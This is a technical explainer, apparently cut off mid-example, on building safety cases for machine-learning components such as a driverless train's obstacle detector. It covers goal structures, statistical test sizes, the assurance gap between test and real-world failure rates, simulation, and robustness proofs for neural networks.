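# Qualitative safety arguments for black-box machine-learning components

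## What a safety case is and what changes when a component is learned from data

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, rail, offshore oil and military sectors already required safety cases in the 1990s. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divided a safety case into parts that engineers still use. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as that a train's brakes respond within two seconds. Evidence is the basis for the claim, such as test results, proofs and field records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and without it, test reports don't show that the claim is true.

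The company that builds or runs the system writes the safety case, and someone else judges it, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. The assessment can be the expensive part. For the computerised protection system of the Darlington reactor in Canada, Bishop and Bloomfield put the software assessment at about 50 person-years, probably more than it took to write the software, and the late start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. They advised writing the case alongside the design, so that a design whose safety can't be argued is dropped early. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), these rules also follow a safety-case approach, and manufacturers must demonstrate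 that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

Safety cases were developed for systems that people designed piece by piece. A machine-learning component is a part of a system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is usually also a black box, meaning that engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot trace its inner workings to human-readable requirements.

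### A detector on a driverless train

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe a good example from safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. A driver watches the track for obstacles, so a driverless train needs a machine to do it. Conventional automation can't do this alone, because nobody can write rules for what every cow, fallen tree or person looks like from a moving cab. Suppose a detector learns the task from data, works from camera images, and may miss at most 1 in 100 hazardous obstacles. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that safe.trAIn considers this limit, a 1% probability of failure on demand, the appropriate objective.

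Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails when the system needs it. For a train's obstacle detector, only encounters with obstacles count as demands. A train may run for months without meeting an obstacle, and during that time even a detector that detected nothing would cause no collision.

The target also means little until someone states the conditions in which it applies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, including the lines, maximum speed, weather and light. A detector that does well in daylight but badly in fog can meet or fail the target depending on whether the domain includes fog.

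A system that always reports an obstacle will never miss one. Thomas and Conrad therefore list the avoidance of unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, alongside the recognition of dangerous objects and of people on or near the track. A real safety case needs separate requirements for missed obstacles and false alarms, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet.

### How a diagram shows the case

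Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them as a goal structure. Researchers at the University of York developed the notation in the early 1990s, and the Assurance Case Working Group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. The group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements. The last column of the table below shows each element for the train.

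| Element | Shape | Content | For the train detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector misses at most 1 in 100 hazardous obstacles |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argue over each known cause of missed obstacles |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of the track tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Scope and definitions | The operational design domain; what counts as "hazardous" |
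| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | The camera delivers images of the specified quality |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | Why 1 in 100 is an acceptable target |

A solid-headed arrow points from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow points to its context. The arrows cannot form loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

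Below the top goal, the branches for a learned component tend to follow the ways it can go wrong. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) draws on earlier work for a structure in which one branch argues that the safety requirements are complete, another that the training and test data are good enough, and another that the model's own weaknesses are under control. The data branch leads down to a claim that the images represent the conditions on the line, with a coverage analysis as its evidence. An assessor can point to that analysis and ask how many of the images show a person in dark clothes at dusk.

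The Working Group warns that drawing an argument does not make it true. By placing two goals under a parent goal, the author asserts that the parent holds if both of them do, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Some authors add a second argument, called a confidence argument, that gives reasons to trust the context, evidence and inferences of the first.

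### The requirement as a contract

"Misses at most 1 in 100 hazardous obstacles" is still too loose to test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, makes the point with the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must see one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton writes the result as a contract. Whenever the input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees:

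$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs, $i$ is any one of them, and $\forall$ means "for every". $A(i)$ is true when the input satisfies the assumptions. $M(i)$ is the output of the machine-learning component, after any conventional checks on the trained model's output. $G(i, M(i))$ is true when the component's output satisfies the guarantees, and the arrow means "implies".

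For the train, it makes sense to treat a whole encounter as one input, meaning the run of images from the moment an obstacle comes into view to the last moment at which braking still helps. $A$ then requires that a hazardous obstacle is present, the conditions lie inside the operational design domain, and the camera is working properly. $G$ holds if the detector reports the obstacle in time. $A$ has to include the presence of an obstacle because otherwise every stretch of empty track would count as a success, and a detector that never reported anything would score close to 100%.

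No realistic detector satisfies this contract for every input, and nobody could check every input anyway. Burton therefore replaces "always" with "often enough":

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\ A(i)\, \wedge\, G(i, M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\ A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

$P(i)$ is the probability that input $i$ occurs in the operational design domain, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all inputs. The sign $\wedge$ means "and". The denominator is the total probability of the inputs that meet the assumptions, and the numerator includes only those whose outputs also meet the guarantees. The fraction is therefore the probability of an acceptable output, given that the assumptions hold. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the minimum acceptable value of this probability. For the train it is 0.99, so the probability of failure on demand can be at most 0.01.

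Most of the difficulty lies in $P$, the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A change in this profile can change the verdict. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain. If a tenth of all encounters happen in heavy rain, it misses 0.95% overall and passes. If a fifth do, the same detector misses 1.4% and fails. Burton notes that for something as complex as automated driving, nobody can ever characterise this distribution perfectly. One response is *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, which sets up a contract for each operating situation before combining them into a global guarantee.

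What engineers can actually compute is a measured failure rate, which Burton writes as $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of tested inputs where } A \text{ holds and } G \text{ fails}}{\text{number of tested inputs where } A \text{ holds}}$$

They then check that $1-\lambda$ is above $AC$. If the detector misses 14 obstacles in 2,000 staged encounters, $\lambda$ is 0.007, and $1-\lambda$ is 0.993, which is above an $AC$ of 0.99. How many encounters are needed to trust this figure is a separate statistical question. Every encounter carries the same weight, so the figure is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles the railway. The assurance gap is the difference between the failure rate that engineers estimate before use and the rate that occurs in use.

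Much of that gap comes from inputs that differ from the ones in the test. Robustness is the degree to which outputs stay correct under a stated disturbance to the inputs, such as sensor noise or slightly dimmer light. The disturbance has to be stated because a detector can be robust to noise and still fail in low sun. Domain shift is a difference between the data used for training and testing and the data the component receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. A train detector whose training and test images all date from summer would have the same problem in the first snow.

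The contract covers only inputs for which $A$ holds, so the train also needs a way to detect when $A$ no longer holds. One attempt at this is out-of-distribution detection, which checks inputs during use and flags those unlike the training data. The National Academies point out that if a check on the operating conditions relies on machine learning, it will make mistakes too.

### Why the usual evidence for software fails

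Ordinary safety-critical software has an established approval process that does not depend on estimating a failure rate. Developers show that the code implements written requirements, that their tests have exercised both the requirements and the code, and that competent people have reviewed all of this work. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines each objective of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, to identify where this process fails for a neural network.

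When a component is learned from data, the safety case first loses traceability. In conventional software, a programmer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and back again. A neural network's behaviour is determined by its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted by a training algorithm, and nobody can identify which weights implement a requirement such as "recognise a person lying across the rails".

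DO-178C requires developers to assess how well their tests cover the requirements and how much of the code the tests run. Neither assessment works well for a neural network, because requirements that exist only in the weights can't be checked for coverage, and code coverage is too easy to achieve. Ordinary programs have many branches, and a branch that no test has reached may hide unintended behaviour or a missing requirement. A typical network has hardly any branches and performs the same simple arithmetic on every image, whether or not the track is empty. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. High code coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the detector works.

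In verification, reviewers check a design for accuracy, consistency and traceability, largely by reading it, but they cannot check a learned component's weights this way. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that tests on data can replace some of this review, but not all of it.

They do find a way for low-criticality software to meet the standard. Developers train the network before the software process begins and hand over the finished model as a design from which programmers write code. The model then counts as a set of low-level requirements, and at Level D, the second lowest of the standard's five levels, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. This reading is legitimate, but it works because the standard demands less at that level, and the weights remain unreadable. It would not help much with the train either. Thomas and Conrad cite a risk analysis that gave selected automated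 driving functions safety integrity levels (the graded scale of rigour in such standards) from 1 up to 3 in exceptional cases.

Thomas and Conrad find the same three problems under the railway software standard, EN 50716, and offer a partial solution. Engineers can divide the operational design domain into many small parts, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. A requirement such as "detects a person on a curved track in light rain" can then be traced to specific training data and tests. This recovers part of the traceability and most of the requirements coverage, but they know of no accepted substitute for code coverage. They expect a component developed this way to reach a low level of integrity at best, with the surrounding system providing the rest, for example through a second detector of a different kind or a plausibility check against a map.

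A formal proof needs a precise statement to prove, and the National Academies note that it is unclear how anyone would specify formally that an image contains a car. Better proving tools do not supply that definition, so the safety argument for perception has to rely on testing.

### Arguments with and without a number

Bishop and Bloomfield sorted safety arguments into three types. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false result, as a proof does. A probabilistic argument uses statistics to produce a number. A qualitative argument, in their sense, relies on compliance with rules that bear only indirectly on the property in question, such as quality-management standards or requirements for staff skills. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also puts process and competence in this category. The term has a broader meaning that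 suits learned components better, in which a qualitative argument gives reasons for a claim without computing its probability, as a quantitative argument would.

Such reasons can be quite good. Zeller and Schnitzer set aside concept drift, the possibility that the things a detector must recognise change over the years, because human beings will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train. Statistics could not improve on that argument about people. The argument is weaker for other things that end up on a railway line, and the National Academies stress that a system in the open world will meet new kinds of object and vehicle even inside its intended domain.

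A real safety case mixes quantitative and qualitative arguments, often within a single branch. "The detector missed 14 obstacles in 2,000 encounters" is quantitative. To conclude from it that the detector will miss at most 1 in 100 in service, someone has to argue that the staged encounters resemble real ones, that the images were labelled correctly, and that the description of the operational design domain includes the conditions that matter. Numbers can support parts of this argument, but the rest has to be qualitative. Burton and Herd concede that it is not always obvious what level of remaining risk such a mixed case has argued for.

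Quantitative evidence also depends on judgement. In safe.trAIn, the engineers turned each concern about the detector into a requirement they could check, usually a threshold on a metric. Zeller and Schnitzer report that experts had to choose some thresholds because it was not always clear how a given weakness affected the safety of the whole train. Similarly, Burton and Herd explain that an engineer may measure robustness with a known confidence interval and still be unable to show that the measurement is relevant to the safety claim, or that the samples met the assumptions behind the statistics.

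## What statistical testing can and cannot show

The detector that missed 14 obstacles in 2,000 staged encounters was within the train's 1% limit, but it may have been lucky. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would miss 14 or fewer about one time in ten. Engineers use statistics to work out how large a test must be to make luck an implausible explanation. The calculation is simplest when the detector misses nothing in the test.

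### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability $p$, and the encounters are independent, so that a miss in one makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting through $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. A worse detector has an even smaller chance. To claim with 95% confidence that the true miss probability is below $p$, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%:

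$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For the train, $p$ is 0.01 and the formula gives 298.1, so the detector needs 299 encounters without a miss. To support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000, it needs 29,956. When $p$ is small, $n$ is close to $3/p$, so making the target ten times as strict requires about ten times as many encounters.

In this test, 95% confidence means that a detector that misses at least 1 in 100 obstacles would pass at most 5% of the time. A detector that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

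If the detector does miss something, engineers have to add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one they saw. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general formula, which for $k$ misses and 95% confidence becomes

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j} \;\leq\; 0.05$$

The bracketed term is the number of ways to place $j$ misses among $n$ encounters. One miss raises the requirement for the 1-in-100 claim from 299 encounters to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. If the team stops at 299 with one miss, it can claim only a miss rate below about 1.6%. The formula allows at most 12 misses in 2,000 encounters, so the test has not shown that the detector with 14 meets the target.

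The team has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 299 encounters, sees one miss, and extends the test to 473, hoping for no more. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 100 can then pass with either no misses in 299 encounters or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Zero-failure tests also often reject good detectors. A detector that misses 1 in 200 obstacles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 299 encounters. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss no more than about 1 in 5,800. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the equivalent rule for driving distance in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that can arise without any fault. The required distance is $-\ln(\alpha)$ divided by the tolerated rate of hazardous events, where $\alpha$ is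 the accepted chance of passing a bad system. The vehicle fails if a single hazardous event occurs within that distance.

### When the target is one in a billion

Aviation has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. If failures occur at a constant rate, one unit would run for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 units in parallel would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that one failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate, and that budgets rarely allow more than 10 units.

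Reliability-growth models also required impractically long testing in an experiment with six programs. To use these models, testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault, and repeat. Engineers then fit a curve to the improvement and extend it to predict how reliable the program is after the last repair. In one of the programs, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. At 10 inputs per second, the target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per mission requires about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. On the fitted curve, reaching that would take 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the predicted time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve keeps its shape so far beyond the data.

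The number of inputs per hour greatly affects how long testing takes. By the same arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test on each, could demonstrate the $10^{-9}$ target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they are usually not real-time systems. The train detector resembles them in that it rarely meets an obstacle, and its target per encounter is far more lenient. Testing it on a few hundred encounters is feasible, but the difficulty is ensuring that they provide valid evidence.

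### What testers have to believe beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time $t$ is

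$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe what the observer believed about the failure rate before the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the formula reduces to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. Setting $t$ equal to $t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of another 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of $10^9$ hours has to watch $10^9$ hours first. For the train, the same reasoning gives a detector with 299 clean encounters about an even chance of getting through the next 300.

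A strong prior belief in the component's reliability would shorten the test, but someone has to justify that belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must more or less believe in that figure before the test starts. Such belief could come from a good record with the same development method. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short, and most methods don't have a documented record that good.

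Debugging improves reliability less and less as it goes on. In the command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

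One solution is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that barred engineers from assuming a probability of failure on demand below $10^{-4}$ for safety-critical software. The train's 1-in-100 target also relies on the rest of the system, although a second detector helps only to the extent that it misses different obstacles from the first.

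Later writers often said that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny this and say it is absurd to think the same limits apply to all systems. Supporting a claim at a given level of confidence takes a certain amount of failure-free testing, and the reader can judge whether that much testing is affordable. They note that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct.

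In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini also argue for stating doubt as a probability. Some engineers they respect think that assigning probabilities to design faults is infeasible and tempts people into self-delusion. Others cite the 1993 paper as a reason to certify software without any numerical demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two camps disagree about which practices make accidents sufficiently rare, which is itself a question about probability. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues add that much of the doubt is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. They therefore expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases.

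The estimated probability of a miss should include the assessor's doubt about the claimed miss rate. Suppose an assessor is 99.5% sure that the detector misses at most 1 in 200 obstacles, and assumes that it misses everything if this belief is wrong. The overall probability of a miss is then at most $0.995 \times 0.005 + 0.005 \times 1$, which is just under 1%. If the assessor is only 95% sure, the same assumption gives a bound of at least 5%, however low the claimed miss rate is.

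### What the calculation takes for granted

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject most of this reasoning for software. The calculation is valid only if every run has the same chance of success, and they describe simple programs for which this is false. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February may run for almost four years without failing. They accept the calculation in special cases, such as a safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

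The usual reply, which Butler and Finelli also give, is that the randomness comes from the inputs, because the software is either right or wrong for each input and nobody knows which input will come next. A network that processes each image separately has no counter that could overflow, so the objection about stored information matters less here than for most software, although code that tracks objects from frame to frame does store information. The objection about the environment applies fully. Daniels and Tudor also point to almost 30 years of passenger service in which no hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) was blamed on software developed under DO-178B or its successor failing to implement its requirements correctly. That record is good, but it covers software whose developers could trace written requirements into code.

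Video makes it easy to violate the assumption of independence. If each of 299 encounters produces 100 frames, the team has 29,900 images, almost enough for a claim of 1 in 10,000. But neighbouring frames show the same cow in the same light, and a detector that misses it in one will probably miss it in the next. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

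Here $n$ is the number of encounters, $m$ is the number of frames in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same encounter. The 29,900 images are equivalent to roughly 590 independent images if $\rho$ is 0.5, and to 299 if $\rho$ is 1.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting tests in whatever unit can defensibly be treated as independent, whether a scenario, a trip or a whole mission. For the train, even whole encounters may be too small a unit. If the team stages all 299 encounters in one week with the same three dummies, a weakness in handling a fourth kind of obstacle will not appear in the data or in any correlation computed from them.

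The test also has to match the operational profile. As Zhao and colleagues point out, an operational design domain lists the permitted conditions without saying how often each one occurs. Once engineers know the frequencies, they can test each condition separately and combine the results:

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the failure probability in condition $i$ and $Op_i$ is the share of encounters in that condition. This lets a team test snow heavily without pretending that it always snows, and some methods feed robustness results into the same kind of sum. The shares still have to come from somewhere, and they change when the railway opens a new line or the climate brings more fog.

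Wrong labels do the most damage when they hide failures. If a labeller overlooks a person at the edge of an image and the detector does too, the team records the miss as a correct result. Repeating the test on the same labels will repeat the mistake.

Finally, the result applies only to the model tested. Daniels and Tudor extend this to the hardware, and they require testing to start again after any software change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Developers of a learned component are constantly tempted to retrain it on the obstacles it missed. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so a model that now finds a cow it had missed may have become worse at finding people. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where the harm a bad repair can do has no upper limit.

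### The assurance gap

A formula can separate these assumptions. Let $\theta_{\text{use}}$ be the failure rate that occurs in use, which is 1 minus the probability of an acceptable output in Burton's contract. The assurance gap is $\theta_{\text{use}} - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the measured failure rate. It splits into three parts:

$$\theta_{\text{use}} - \lambda = (\theta_{\text{use}} - \theta_{\text{test}}) + (\theta_{\text{test}} - \theta_{\text{label}}) + (\theta_{\text{label}} - \lambda)$$

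$\theta_{\text{test}}$ is the tested model's true failure rate over unlimited encounters under the test conditions. $\theta_{\text{label}}$ is the failure rate the team would record in the same unlimited test with labels of the same quality. The first bracket contains differences in profile and changes to the model, the second contains label errors, and the third contains chance.

More testing reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for differences between test conditions and real use. Suppose a detector must miss no more than 1% of encounters, and it misses none in 30,000 tests, all in dry weather. If a tenth of real encounters happen in heavy rain and it misses a fifth of those, its miss rate in use is at least 2%, twice the limit. For this reason, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concludes that engineers need qualitative arguments as well as statistical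 confidence to close the gap between test results and safety in use.

| Assumption | What engineers can check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters are independent | Whether misses cluster by day, site or type of dummy | Whether all the encounters share a condition that the team never varied |
| The test matches the operational profile | Records of weather, light and obstacles on the line | Whether the records include rare conditions and will hold in future years |
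| The labels are correct | Agreement between several labellers | Whether the labellers all overlook the same things |
| The model is unchanged | Software version, hardware and camera settings | Whether results from an older version still apply after retraining |

### Putting the doubts into the number

A team at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering tried to move some of these doubts out of the written argument and into the calculation. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, start from the upper limit on the failure rate that a test supports and adjust it step by step. In simpler symbols, their result is

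$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \;\leq\; (t+\ell)(1-s-d) + s(1-e)$$

Here $t$ is the upper limit from testing, $\ell$ is the share of wrong labels, and $s$ is the share of uses outside the intended scope. A runtime check catches a share $d$ of the component's failures within the scope, and another catches a share $e$ of the uses outside it. The formula is deliberately pessimistic in that it treats every wrong label as a hidden failure and every undetected use outside the scope as unsafe.

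The paper's example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Testing must show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of missing a sign without warning is at most 0.002. With 100,000 test images and perfect labels, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. The table shows how each added consideration changes the limit on $t$.

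| What the calculation includes | Highest $t$ with perfect labels | Highest $t$ with 1 in 1,000 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also 0.05% of uses outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also a runtime check that catches 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a location check that catches 49.5% of uses outside the scope | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Applying the same method to the train makes its test longer. Suppose 0.2% of encounters fall outside the operational design domain, 0.3% of labels are wrong, and there are no runtime checks. The highest acceptable $t$ falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and the number of clean encounters required rises from 299 to 596. If 1% of the labels are wrong, no amount of testing can support the claim. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need labels with an error rate below 1 in 10,000, which may be harder to achieve than the 30,000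 encounters.

The credit a runtime check can be given depends on how many failures it was tested on. The 30% in the example is a lower confidence limit from a sample in which the check caught 85 of about 200 failures. A better detector fails less often, which leaves fewer failures to test the check on. If a check caught 6 of the train detector's 14 misses, or 43%, the 95% lower limit would be only about 21%. The formula also credits the check with catching some failures hidden by wrong labels, although nobody measured its performance on those. Without that credit, the last figure in the table falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011.

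Some inputs to the formula depend on judgement. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually can't provide the share of uses outside the scope, so experts have to estimate it pessimistically. They advise using learned out-of-distribution detectors but leaving them out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope to test them on. A satellite position check is easier to include, since engineers can estimate how often it detects that a car has left Germany. The formula also assumes, without testing it, that the test images represent German roads.

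### Rare failures and simulation

Most tests of a good system are uneventful, and recent work tries to waste fewer of them. Dietrich and colleagues use importance sampling, which means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. They first train a statistical model to find the conditions in which a simulated system fails. They then draw a share $\alpha$ of the tests from that region and the rest from normal operation. Each result gets a weight equal to the condition's frequency in normal operation divided by its frequency in the test, so a failure in a condition that the test makes 20 times as common counts as one twentieth of a failure. The upper limit on the failure probability is then

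$$\epsilon = \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

$\bar{Z}$ is the weighted failure rate in $N$ tests, $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of error. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, this limit approached the true failure probability at a rate close to $1/N$ with importance sampling, compared with about $1/\sqrt{N}$ with ordinary random testing. Halving the gap between the limit and the true probability therefore takes about twice as many tests with importance sampling, compared with four times as many with ordinary testing.

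Importance sampling saves tests only if some of them fail. If none do, the first two terms vanish, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and 95% confidence the upper limit on the failure rate is about $17/N$, compared with $3/N$ under the zero-failure rule. A team that expects no failures would therefore need more than 1,700 tests to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 using importance sampling, but only 299 using the zero-failure rule. Importance sampling is more useful when a system is known to fail in a small part of its domain and engineers want to know how much that part contributes to the overall failure rate.

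DNV, a certification company with a co-author on the paper, describes this method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and stresses that the guarantee holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed frequencies are right. The method also needs a formula for those frequencies. Engineers might write one for distance, speed and light level, but nobody can write one for every possible camera image.

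Zhao and colleagues compare random testing with scenario testing, in which engineers look for failures by dividing the domain into categories and testing each one. They conclude that neither method is always better for improving a system. Suppose a team has 400 tests and, for scenario testing, divides them equally among 20 categories. If snow accounts for 1% of real encounters, random testing would include about 4 tests in snow, so scenario testing, with 20, is more likely to find a fault that appears only there. If the fault appears only in clear daylight, which accounts for 40% of encounters, random testing would do much better because it would include about 160 tests in those conditions.

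Simulation makes it easier to run many tests, but someone then has to show that the simulator gives the right failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing it with a limited set of real tests, and illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%. To pass, a simulator must give 95% confidence that its estimate differs from the real-world estimate by less than 2 percentage points. The first simulator gives 2.25% and does not pass. An improved simulator gives 2.9% and passes. Running 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator then gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the near-miss rate.

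That interval describes the simulator, and it is much more precise than the link between the simulator and reality. The measured real rate of 3.4% lies outside the interval. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would also be useless for the train, whose whole allowance is 1%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures make the comparison even harder, and that a simulator can match the real rate while producing very different failures. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a set of 500 real tests will contain no failures about 95% of the time, and a simulator in which nothing ever fails will then match the observed rate exactly.

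## Robustness: what proofs and measurements establish

Testing a detector shows what it does with the test images, while a mathematical proof can cover every image in a precisely defined set, including images no camera has recorded. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged.

### What local robustness means

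Suppose a network $f$ gives an image $x$ the label $f(x)$, such as "obstacle". The network is locally robust at $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x':\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)$$

Here $x'$ is any altered version of the image, and $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, each pixel can become up to 8 steps lighter or darker, independently of its neighbours. Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write this distance as 8/255. Other definitions use the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An adversarial example is an altered image within the permitted distance that the model labels differently from the original.

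The robustness formula doesn't require the label to be correct. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. They call robustness to the correct label "astuteness". A safety case needs astuteness, so a proof of robustness at $x$ supports the case only if someone knows the correct label for $x$.

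The property is also local. A proof for one photograph of a cow does not extend to another photograph, so engineers have to repeat the proof for many images and then argue that those images represent conditions on the railway.

### A proof by hand

Many verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, specialise in networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a toy detector with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two ReLUs and one score $y$:

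$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-0.2$$

The detector reports an obstacle if $y$ is positive. For the image $(0.6,\,0.4)$, $h_1$ is 1.0, $h_2$ is 0.2 and $y$ is 0.6, so it reports an obstacle.

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, carries the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest possible score is $0.8-0.4-0.2=0.2$, which is positive, so no permitted change can make the detector miss the obstacle.

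With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the result is undecided, because the same method finds neither a proof nor an adversarial example. Now $h_1$ can be as low as 0.6 and $h_2$ as high as 0.6, which gives a lowest score of $-0.2$. But the method has combined two extremes that cannot occur in the same image, since $h_1$ is 0.6 only when $x_1$ is 0.4 and $h_2$ is 0.6 only when $x_1$ is 0.8.

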